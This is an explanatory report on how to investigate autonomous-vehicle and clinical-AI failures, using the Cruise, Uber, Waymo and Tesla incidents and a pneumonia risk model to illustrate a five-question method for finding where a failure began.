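She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before contact, when the taxi was 21.5 feet from the point where it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a brake command could have prevented contact. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a brake command 0.25 seconds before contact, after detecting that something occupied the space ahead, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

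Koopman concludes from the 0.78-second figure that the taxi had time to avoid her, but strictly, that is true only if the software needed no time to register that she had landed. Realistically, the taxi had to start braking earlier, and braking when the Nissan struck her would have been two seconds ahead of the deadline for a brake command. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Its claim that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, since people often take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But as Koopman also argues, this doesn't excuse the software for failing to predict the danger.

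The car's behavior after contact had a different explanation. The software chose its response based on which part of the car had hit her, which it estimated from her last tracked position. She was so low and close to the bumper that the relevant lidar sensors could detect little more than a raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its procedure for a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane and stop there.

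The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software looked for another place to stop. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the taxi started moving again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

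Exponent also found that the software's failure to keep labelling the woman as a pedestrian just before impact, which recalls Tempe, made no difference to what the taxi did afterwards. Cruise's collision procedure treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as if it were a person. The error that mattered was the wrong location, so saying that the car failed to recognize a pedestrian is literally true but a poor description of the dragging.

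Other evidence filled gaps in the vehicle's data. A contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. The first videos to reach Cruise's staff ended before the dragging, and the full video became available nearly five hours after the crash. Fortune (2024) reported that even an exhaustive internal investigation couldn't determine exactly what the remote assistance team saw that evening. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one operator saw the woman on the hood and another saw the taxi already pulling over, but the law firm couldn't question either of them.

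In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, it could make them pull over after a collision when they should stay put. Koopman recommends that vehicles wait for remote assistance before moving at all. The response was more cautious when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB, which is still investigating the crash, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, a remote assistant called 911, and the assistant directed the car to the curb only later.

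### Why one probable cause seldom suffices

In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. These findings are well supported, but the statement leaves out that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.

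Investigators can use the timeline to estimate what would have happened if one thing had been different. An attentive safety driver could probably have stopped. Volvo's automatic emergency braking might also have saved the woman, but Uber had disabled it because of possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, the braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber ran the recorded data through newer software that kept the position history and allowed for jaywalkers, the software labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

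Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. Still, the results suggest that any one of several changes could have prevented her death. Which one to call the cause depends partly on who will use the finding. A fleet manager needs to know about the supervision of safety drivers, and a software team needs to know about the discarded positions.

Exponent explained separately why the taxi hit the woman in San Francisco and why it moved again afterwards, and declined to name a single root cause for the whole incident. This seems the better practice, because preventing the collision wouldn't have fixed the problem that made the taxi move again. A correct estimate of the impact location would have kept the taxi still, and a correct map probably would have too. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to either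 event.

### The records a hospital would need

Investigators can use the same method on a clinical AI failure if they have records of the input data, the model version, the output shown, the time someone saw it, and the action taken.

A rerun must use the data the software had at the time, which may differ from what the patient's chart contains now. Suppose a sepsis score runs at 10 p.m. and gives a woman a risk of 9%, below the hospital's 15% alarm threshold. A blood sample taken at 9:30 shows a high white-cell count, but the laboratory doesn't file the result until 10:20. The chart lists the result under 9:30. If an investigator reruns the score the next week with everything dated before 10 p.m., it gives 18%, and the software seems to have failed to raise an alarm, although it didn't have the blood result at the time. The investigator therefore needs to know when each value became available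 to the software, as well as when it was measured.

The recorded version should cover the hospital's own settings, such as the alarm threshold, as well as the supplier's software. The output record should include scores that raised no alarm, because a missed case has only such scores. For language models, the hospital needs a record of the doctor's full text, any hidden instructions, the settings and the answer. Asking the same question again can't replace this record, because the model's wording may vary each time and the supplier may have since replaced the model.

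The hardest thing to establish is who saw the output. Electronic records normally log who opened a patient's chart and when, but a nurse who opened it at 10:14 may have been looking for a drug dose and never noticed the score. Uber had a camera pointed at its safety driver's face, and hospitals have nothing similar. Actions such as ordering antibiotics usually leave a timed entry, but a decision to wait often doesn't.

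There appears to be no published count of how often hospitals can produce all five records. The gaps Babic and colleagues found in FDA reports are only a hint, since the hospitals may have known more than the reports contained. A hospital could test itself by choosing 20 past patients at random, including some for whom the software raised no alert, and trying to recover all five records for each.

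## Classifying a failure by where it began

Once investigators have a timeline, they can ask which step failed first. The answer matters mostly because it shows what to fix. If a car detected a pedestrian but its planner didn't account for her, training the detector on more pictures of pedestrians won't help. If a hospital set the threshold for its sepsis alarm too high, retraining the model that produces the score may not help either.

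### Five questions

The investigator should first write down which decision the system's output was meant to support, then answer five questions in order, one vehicle or patient at a time.

| Question | Evidence for a "yes" | Where a "no" points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the input adequate? | A specialist who sees only the recorded data, and doesn't know the outcome, can find the object or abnormality | Sensors, scanner, missing data |
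| 2. Did the software represent the object or finding? | The object list or the flagged findings include it, in roughly the right place | Perception |
| 3. Did the software estimate its future, or the risk, correctly? | Similar forecasts come true about as often as they should | Prediction |
| 4. Was the action right, given that estimate? | The action would have been sensible if the estimate had been true | Planning, alarm threshold, clinical decision |
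| 5. Did a person have a fair chance to correct it? | Someone had the information, the time and the authority to step in | Warnings, displays, staffing |

The investigator answers each question "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The first "no" marks where the failure began, but the investigator should still answer the remaining questions because later steps may have failed too. In the Tempe crash, the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are "no", and the answer to question 5 is "yes" because an attentive safety driver could probably have stopped the car.

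If the answer to question 1 is "no," the software may still be at fault. A car that can't see well enough should slow down or stop, so question 4 still applies.

Question 3 is the hardest to answer from a single event, because poor calibration only shows up across many forecasts. Without a set of similar forecasts to check, the answer is usually "can't tell".

Answering question 5 takes some judgment about what counts as fair. A nurse who gets 40 sepsis alerts in a shift, none with a reason attached, has less chance to act on the right one than someone reading the hospital's log would think.

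### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable" flood water and continued at reduced speed. The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to AJC (2026), the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's news site.

If Waymo's account is accurate, the input was good enough to detect the water, and the software represented it. The first "no" seems to come at question 4, since a car that detects a possibly impassable lane shouldn't drive into it.

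The word "potentially" leaves room for another explanation. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that the lane is impassable. Driving into deep water has a cost *w*, and stopping needlessly has a cost *s*. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* > *s* / (*s* + *w*)

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 2%. A car that estimated *p* at 1% and drove on would have applied the rule correctly to a bad estimate, so it would have failed at question 3. A car that estimated *p* at 40% and drove on would have failed at question 4, although someone watching from the roadside would see the same behavior in both cases.

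Waymo's logs might settle this, but the company left the field for the cause blank in its recall report. It described the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting the water, so a planning failure is the best classification on the public record. The main alternative is that the system misjudged the water's depth. (Motor1, a car news site, reports that Waymo's system uses its sensors to gauge depth and tell puddles from flooded roads.) Waymo also said the defect was limited to faster roads. Perhaps the software was less likely to stop there because of the traffic behind, but that is a guess. The answer to question 5 is "can't tell", because nobody was in the car and Waymo's report doesn't mention a remote assistant.

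On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This first repair, applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles, changed neither the estimate nor the decision. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and told the company to file an amended report describing it.

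Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. One Waymo car had to be recovered, and the water delayed "a handful" of others. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory, and that official alerts are only one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather. The Next Web concluded that the interim limits had not been enough.

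One Atlanta passenger said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church parking lot. If she is right, this failure was different from the one in the recall, which involved faster roads, and repairing the recalled defect might not have helped her. Waymo didn't answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

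Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy by early December 2026. In November, a Waymo car in San Francisco made something closer to the opposite error when it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). A rule to stop for all water would be a poor fix because it could cause more blockages like this one, though a single incident doesn't show that Waymo had made its software more cautious.

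### Asthma and pneumonia

A prediction can fit the data well and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

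The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, but 20% would die if they were at home. A model trained on hospital records learns the first of these two risks, while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the second:

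P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, treated at home) = 20%

The 5% estimate is accurate and well calibrated as long as doctors don't use it to change who gets intensive care. Testing the model on more hospital records wouldn't expose the problem, because the asthma patients in those records also got intensive care.

The answer to question 3 therefore depends on which risk the investigator means, which is why the investigator writes down the decision first. For the decision to send patients home, the answer is "no". Adjusting the admission threshold wouldn't fix the failure, because the model ranks patients with asthma below patients who are in less danger. The mistake was to predict deaths under existing care and treat the result as the risk without that care.

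### What other schemes are good for

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. Another series, ISO 26262, covers faults. ISO (2022) calls a weakness in a system's specification or performance a "functional insufficiency". A triggering condition activates the weakness. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the standards body ASAM, describes triggering conditions as features of a driving scenario that set off a possibly hazardous reaction by the system.

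In San Antonio, the triggering condition was deep water on a faster road. The insufficiency was in the specification if the developers never required the car to stop, or in the car's performance if it couldn't judge depth. Separating the triggering condition from the insufficiency stops investigators from settling for "flooding caused it" and encourages developers to look for other conditions that could activate the same weakness, such as the burst water main. The pneumonia model can also be described as having a flawed specification, although ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles.

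System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst maps every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the feedback it gets. A command, or control action, can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't give it when safety requires it.
- The controller gives it when it creates a hazard.
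- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The car in San Antonio never gave the command to stop. In Atlanta, Waymo's operations staff were also controllers, and they gave the command to suspend service only after cars had got stuck. STPA is the best of these schemes for failures that involve a vehicle, a remote assistant and a company's procedures together. Engineers mostly use it to find hazards before an accident. An analyst using it still needs records to tell whether a missing command came from a bad estimate or a bad rule.

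*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general method for auditing AI to clinical systems. The auditor defines the system's intended use and impact, maps the parts that could contribute to errors, collects documents, tests the system and reflects on the results. The tests include looking for patterns among known errors, comparing performance across groups of patients and trying to make the system fail.

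Liu and colleagues distinguish an algorithmic error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which recurs under certain conditions. The five questions can't be used to tell the two apart, because they cover one event at a time. In the audit, a correct output also counts as an error if it clearly came from flawed reasoning. For example, a skin-cancer program that responds to the marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles would be in error even when the patient has cancer, because it is likely to be wrong about other patients.

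The audit suits hospitals because it separates what users can change from what only the developer can. A hospital can't retrain the program, but it can stop drawing on patients' skin before photographing it. An auditor would have a good chance of catching the asthma problem at the first stage, when defining what the score is for. The audit depends partly on failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and ranks the risks. Liu and colleagues warn that this technique has problems with reproducibility and completeness, so two teams may produce different lists.

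Device reports use problem codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The 27 top-level categories that Ren and colleagues used include A09 for output, A11 for software, A23 for usage and A26 for insufficient information. These codes help regulators search and count reports from different countries, and a reporter can choose one without knowing the cause. But they are a poor guide to where a failure began. A missed collapsed lung could go under output, because the result was wrong, or under software, because a program produced it. The IMDRF has separate codes for investigation findings, but those are useful only after someone has investigated.

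### When coders disagree

Two researchers on Ren and colleagues' team independently assigned problem codes to European safety notices about AI devices. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two coders each spread 100 failures evenly over five categories, they would agree on about 20 by chance. If they agreed on 84, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.80.

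That is good agreement, but both coders read the same manufacturers' notices, so they could easily agree on a wrong account. Even a few disagreements can affect a conclusion. Ren and colleagues concluded that usage problems triggered recalls most often, but they counted 12 recalled devices with usage problems, 11 with software problems and 10 with output problems, so recoding two or three devices could change the order.

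Nobody has measured how well coders agree on the five questions. They would probably disagree most about whether the input or the perception was at fault, and about whether the estimate or the action was. The specialist's check in the table helps with the first problem. For the second, a sensible rule is to blame either step only if the estimate was logged, and otherwise to write "can't tell". Two people should code each case separately, preferably without knowing how badly it ended, and publish their level of agreement before they discuss their differences.

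### Several causes at once

ISO's example of the problem is a driver-assistance system with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. A weakness in the sensing can send the car along a wrong path, and a weakness in the camera can stop the system from noticing that the driver has looked away. Harm can occur only when the driver is inattentive and the triggering conditions for both weaknesses are present in the same scenario. An investigator who had to choose one category would overlook the other possible repairs.

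A database of failures should therefore store all five answers for each case, with the first "no" in a separate column. The totals for the five questions will overlap because one case can have several "no" answers. If 60 of 100 crashes have a "no" for perception and 50 have one for planning, at least 10 have both.

Waymo's fix for the coned-off freeway lanes also addressed several steps. According to NHTSA's recall report, the new software is better at recognising construction zones (question 2). It also prioritises them more appropriately over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one (question 4). Waymo also lets remote assistants do more if a car enters a zone (question 5). The seven cars that drove between the cones may not all have failed at the same step, so the questions need to be answered separately for each car.

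### When the steps can't be read

When a network maps pixels directly to steering, an investigator can't answer questions 2, 3 and 4 separately from the log. ISO 21448 can still cover such a network, because it allows an insufficiency to be attributed to the whole vehicle. The investigator can answer questions 1 and 5 and record everything between them as a failure of the driving software at an unknown step.

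Experiments can help narrow down where a failure began. Suppose an end-to-end car slows and then drives into a flood. The investigator can run the software again on the recorded video with the water edited out. If the car no longer slows, the water had affected its behaviour, so "it did not see the water" is wrong for this car too. The investigator can then vary the apparent depth. If the car slows more for deeper water but never stops, it probably has a problem with choosing actions. If it responds the same way to a puddle and a metre of water, it probably can't judge depth. Neither result is conclusive, partly because edited video may be unfamiliar input.

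Researchers can also train a small model, called a probe, to detect something such as a flooded lane from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information was present, but the network may not have used it. Similarly, some end-to-end systems do produce an object list, but the part that chooses the path may also receive other signals from the network. In that case, a pedestrian's presence on the list doesn't prove that detecting her affected the path.

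The pneumonia project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, but nobody could read what it had learned. The team knew about the asthma pattern only because the rule-based model, trained on the same data, had revealed it. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but it might have learned other dangerous patterns unnoticed, so they judged it too risky and chose logistic regression for use with patients. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows each factor's contribution separately, so a doctor can find the asthma term and remove or correct it.

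## Investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust

When a car crashes in bad visibility, its camera footage may be almost entirely white. The investigator has to work out what each sensor could have picked up in those conditions, whether the system detected that its view was poor, and whether it warned the driver in time. NHTSA has been asking Tesla these questions since October 2024.

### How bad visibility affects each sensor

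Low sun degrades a camera's image in two ways. Pixels that receive more light than they can measure all record the same maximum value, so a pale van in front of the sun disappears into the glare. Light also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which spreads a haze over the image and hides dark objects that appear some distance from the sun.

Fog has a similar effect on the whole scene. Droplets scatter away some of the light coming from a distant car and scatter daylight towards the camera, so the car fades into grey. Its contrast *C* falls with distance *d*:

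*C* = *C*₀ e^(−*βd*)

*C*₀ is the contrast close up, and *β* depends on how dense the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, so *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast.

Lidar supplies its own light, which has to cross the fog twice. The fog multiplies the return from the same car by e^(−2*βd*), leaving about 5% of its strength in clear air. A sensitive lidar may still detect it. Droplets near the sensor also reflect part of each pulse, which can create false objects. Software can often separate these reflections from the car's because they arrive earlier. Glare is a smaller problem for lidar because a filter blocks most light of a different colour from the laser's.

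Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, so heavy rain weakens the echo. Radar's main weakness is coarse detail. A radar that can separate objects only when they are at least one degree apart detects two objects 100 metres away as one unless they are about 1.7 metres apart. Many radars also measure height poorly, so a stopped car can be mistaken for a sign above the road. To prevent needless braking, engineers have often made the software ignore echoes from stationary objects.

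| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Saturated pixels, haze over the picture | Some noise, shorter range | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weak returns, false objects nearby | Almost no effect |
| Dust | As in fog, plus dirt on the lens | As in fog, plus dirt on the cover | Little effect if dry |
| Rain | Drops blur the view, wet roads reflect lights | Stray returns, wet roads deflect pulses | Weaker echoes in heavy rain |
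| Snow | Flakes hide objects, lying snow hides lane markings | Stray returns from flakes | Little effect in the air, but wet snow on the cover can block it |

Cameras and lidar both depend on light, so dense fog can make both fail at once. Adding lidar to a camera therefore helps more in glare than in fog, where radar is the better backup.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed 71-year-old Johna Story on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that cars had already crashed there because of blinding glare, and that Story had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them. Police said a Tesla Model Y hit a stopped Toyota and then Story just after 5 p.m.,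 according to an Associated Press story carried by KQED. Carscoops reported that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead.

The earlier collision suggests that the glare had defeated human drivers too, but that doesn't excuse the Tesla for failing to slow down.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The agency now counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It had learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the news media and two from Tesla during the inquiry. NHTSA also planned to analyze six more recent incidents that might be related.

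Tesla's answers revealed crashes beyond those NHTSA had already reviewed, in similar conditions and again with missing or late warnings. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many there were.

It would help to know which of the two happened in each crash. If FSD was tracking a car that then disappeared into the glare, the software had a good reason to slow down, because the car was probably still there. Better use of the car's tracking history might have been enough to prevent the crash, as it might have been in Tempe. If FSD never detected the car, it had no history to use.

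The true number of crashes may be higher than nine, because NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's labelling may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Some reports also arrived late. Tesla reported the Arizona death on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA began an audit of numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. A late report may be lawful if the company received notice late, but it delays the search for similar crashes.

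### Not seeing, and not knowing it

When NHTSA opened the case, it described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". By 2026 it had narrowed the problem to a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded FSD's performance and to warn the driver.

A camera that can't pick out a stopped car in glare has a sensing problem, which another sensor or a better camera might fix. A system that doesn't detect how poor its view is has a different problem. It will carry on at full speed, and fixing it requires a reliable check on the quality of the view. A car with only the first problem can still be fairly safe, because it can slow down or alert the driver while there is time.

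A poor camera view can be hard to detect because a vehicle detector can give the same output, "no vehicle ahead", for an empty road and for a completely white image. The software needs other evidence, such as the share of saturated pixels or how far ahead it can detect lane markings. A second type of sensor can also help. If radar detects something 80 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing, one of them must be wrong.

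Tesla developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That claim is weak, because an alert that came half a second earlier would affect a crash even if it didn't prevent it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

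Tesla also has to limit false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that visibility is dangerously bad in one of every 1,000 minutes driven. A detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would raise about ten false alarms for every true one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

This may be why Tesla made one of its alerts less conspicuous, though the company hasn't publicly explained the change. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers who aren't looking at the screen need the warning most, but a silent yellow message is of little use to them.

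The five questions for classifying a failure can separate these problems. If a specialist can't find the stopped Toyota in the Arizona video, the first "no" is at question 1, the quality of the input. Driving on at speed with such a poor view would add a "no" at question 4, and a warning that came too late for the driver to act would add another at question 5.

### How late can a warning come?

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) towards a stopped car that its cameras can't see. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The stopping-distance formula used for the Tempe crash gives

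*d* = 29.1 × 2.5 + 29.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 133 metres

The car covers that distance in about 4.6 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before impact. Later warnings have the following results:

| Warning before impact at constant speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Stops with about 12 metres to spare |
| 4 seconds | Hits the car at about 34 mph |
| 3 seconds | Hits the car at about 57 mph |
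| 2 seconds | Hits the car at 65 mph |

A warning four seconds before impact could still save a life, since a car that slows from 65 mph to 34 mph keeps little more than a quarter of its kinetic energy. A warning two seconds before impact achieves nothing, although the log would correctly show that the system alerted the driver before the crash. Investigators should therefore record how long before impact an alert came, not just whether there was one.

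The example optimistically assumes that the driver brakes hard as soon as the alert sounds. An alert about poor visibility doesn't tell the driver that there is a car ahead, and a driver who looks up into the same glare may spend another second or two trying to see what is wrong.

In dust, even an immediate alert can be too late. If a stopped car is 60 metres inside a dust cloud, a Tesla at 65 mph reaches it about two seconds after entering. The system has to recognise the cloud and slow down before entering it. With 60 metres of visibility, a driver with the same reaction time and brakes can stop for a stationary car only at speeds up to about 37 mph.

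### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026, contains 24 requests, and several cover the quantities in this calculation. NHTSA asked how long FSD takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, how long after the alert it disengages, and whether it brakes or steers in the meantime. It also asked which conditions FSD can't recognise at all.

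NHTSA requested the maximum distances at which FSD can detect an object and classify it in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A large gap between the clear-air and glare distances would suggest a sensing problem. If FSD also gave no alert when conditions shortened its range, this would suggest a problem with its self-check.

NHTSA wants counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the degradation detector, along with the thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased the number of misses. An investigator looking only at crashes could easily overlook that trade-off.

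NHTSA requested crash records that include the software version, the alerts, the time from the last alert to the crash, the speed at impact and the video. It also wants a recreation of what the driver's screen would have shown. The request covers crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, compared with 30 seconds for mandatory crash reports.

Other requests concern what drivers had reason to expect. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies that the system can do more than it can. These are fair questions in a defect investigation, because drivers who believe those posts have less reason to take over in a whiteout.

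On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA, the company said it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw measurements from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail that processing discards, but it can't restore detail in saturated pixels, and it wouldn't let the camera see through fog. NHTSA asked Tesla for test results and for an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

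Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 to complete eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and needless braking. The answers on timing, detection distances and the missing chime were still due in August. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to still be open, with no recall and no published answers. It is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

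Tesla settled a lawsuit brought by Story's daughter, on undisclosed terms. Its executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problems, according to Transport Topics.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Musk argues that people drive using only their eyes, so cars should be able to drive using only cameras. KQED reported that he has called lidar a "fool's errand". He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to select which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict.

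The second argument has some force. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking before the Tempe crash partly because of possible radar interference. Radar also didn't stop Teslas from hitting parked emergency vehicles, and it offers little protection against such crashes if its software ignores stationary objects. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after 11 of these crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Tesla began to drop radar only in mid-2021, so most of those cars probably had it.

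The comparison with human eyes is less convincing. People also crash in glare, as they had on Interstate 17 before the Tesla arrived, so a car that only matched human vision would still have many of these crashes. Using only cameras avoids disagreement between sensors, but it also removes useful evidence that one of them has failed.

In a March 2025 video, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a child-sized dummy. The Tesla stopped when bright lights shone towards it but hit the dummy in dense artificial fog and under heavy water spray, while a car with lidar stopped every time. The test was small, used Autopilot instead of FSD, and its lidar car came from Luminar, which sold lidar. It shows that some fog and spray can defeat Tesla's cameras when a good lidar still works, but it doesn't show how often drivers meet such conditions.

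That July, the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested more than 30 models in staged hazards. Two Teslas did best in the motorway tests, passing five of the six scenarios and beating several cars with lidar. This is good evidence that software can matter more than the number of sensors. But most of the scenarios tested how cars handle traffic situations, such as a construction site at night, so they are weak evidence about glare, fog or dust.

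NHTSA's nine crashes are more relevant to bad visibility, but there is no comparison group to show how many of them a Tesla with radar would have avoided. At least one of the cars may have had radar. CarComplaints' *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality* lists a 2019 Model 3 in one of the first four crashes, and Tesla fitted radar to that model at the time, although FSD now relies only on cameras.

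Tesla may hold better evidence. It gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title suggests that radar helped, but the contents aren't public and could be anything from a few anecdotes to a proper comparison. NHTSA has asked for the tests and data behind the document, and for any validation in poor visibility from before and after Tesla dropped radar. The most useful test would run the software with and without radar on the same recorded drives through glare, fog and dust, and count how many stopped vehicles each version detected in time to brake.

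## Investigating vehicles that see the objects but misread the situation

Waymo's vehicles have hit things and broken traffic laws in good visibility because the software mispredicted what another road user would do or misjudged what the situation required. Although radar can find a stopped car in fog, no sensor can measure whether a school bus is waiting for children or for the car in front of it. Video alone is less helpful for investigating these cases because it shows what was on the road but not what the software predicted would happen next.

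### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup along the shared center turn lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, the impacts were gentle and nobody was hurt.

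In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed a wrong prediction of the towed pickup's motion, caused by a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Vehicles nearly always travel in the direction they point, so orientation is normally a good guide to where they will go. If the software expected a pickup angled 15 degrees away from the lane to drive in that direction at 25 mph, it would predict that the pickup would be about 9 metres to the side after three seconds, when it would still be in the lane. Waymo hasn't published the real angle or explained how its software used it, so this is only a likely mechanism.

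The pickup's past movement should have corrected the prediction. Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests a similar loss of data. Perhaps Waymo's software treated the pickup's angle as temporary, as it would be for a turning vehicle. An investigator could check this by comparing the predicted paths with the recorded positions second by second.

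The second collision shows that a fleet can repeat a mistake within minutes because all its cars run the same software. It doesn't show that such tows are common, since both cars hit the same pickup. Waymo updated its cars between December 20 and January 12, and recalled the old software on 444 vehicles in February after several discussions with NHTSA.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

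Drivers in Texas must stop and wait when they meet a school bus loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, unless the bus is on the other side of a divided road. Waymo's software is also designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how these two aims conflicted.

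On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its system predicted the intentions of other road users, and it deployed the software widely in mid-September. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. They drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

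A school bus that is loading children and one that is stuck behind a car are both stationary, but their lights distinguish them. Suppose a stationary school bus is four times as likely to be loading as to be stuck, and that its red lights flash 95% of the time when it is loading and 1% of the time when it is stuck. Seeing the lights flash then raises the odds that it is loading from 4:1 to 380:1. Software that made good use of the lights should therefore seldom have been wrong. Waymo hasn't publicly explained why its software made the wrong prediction.

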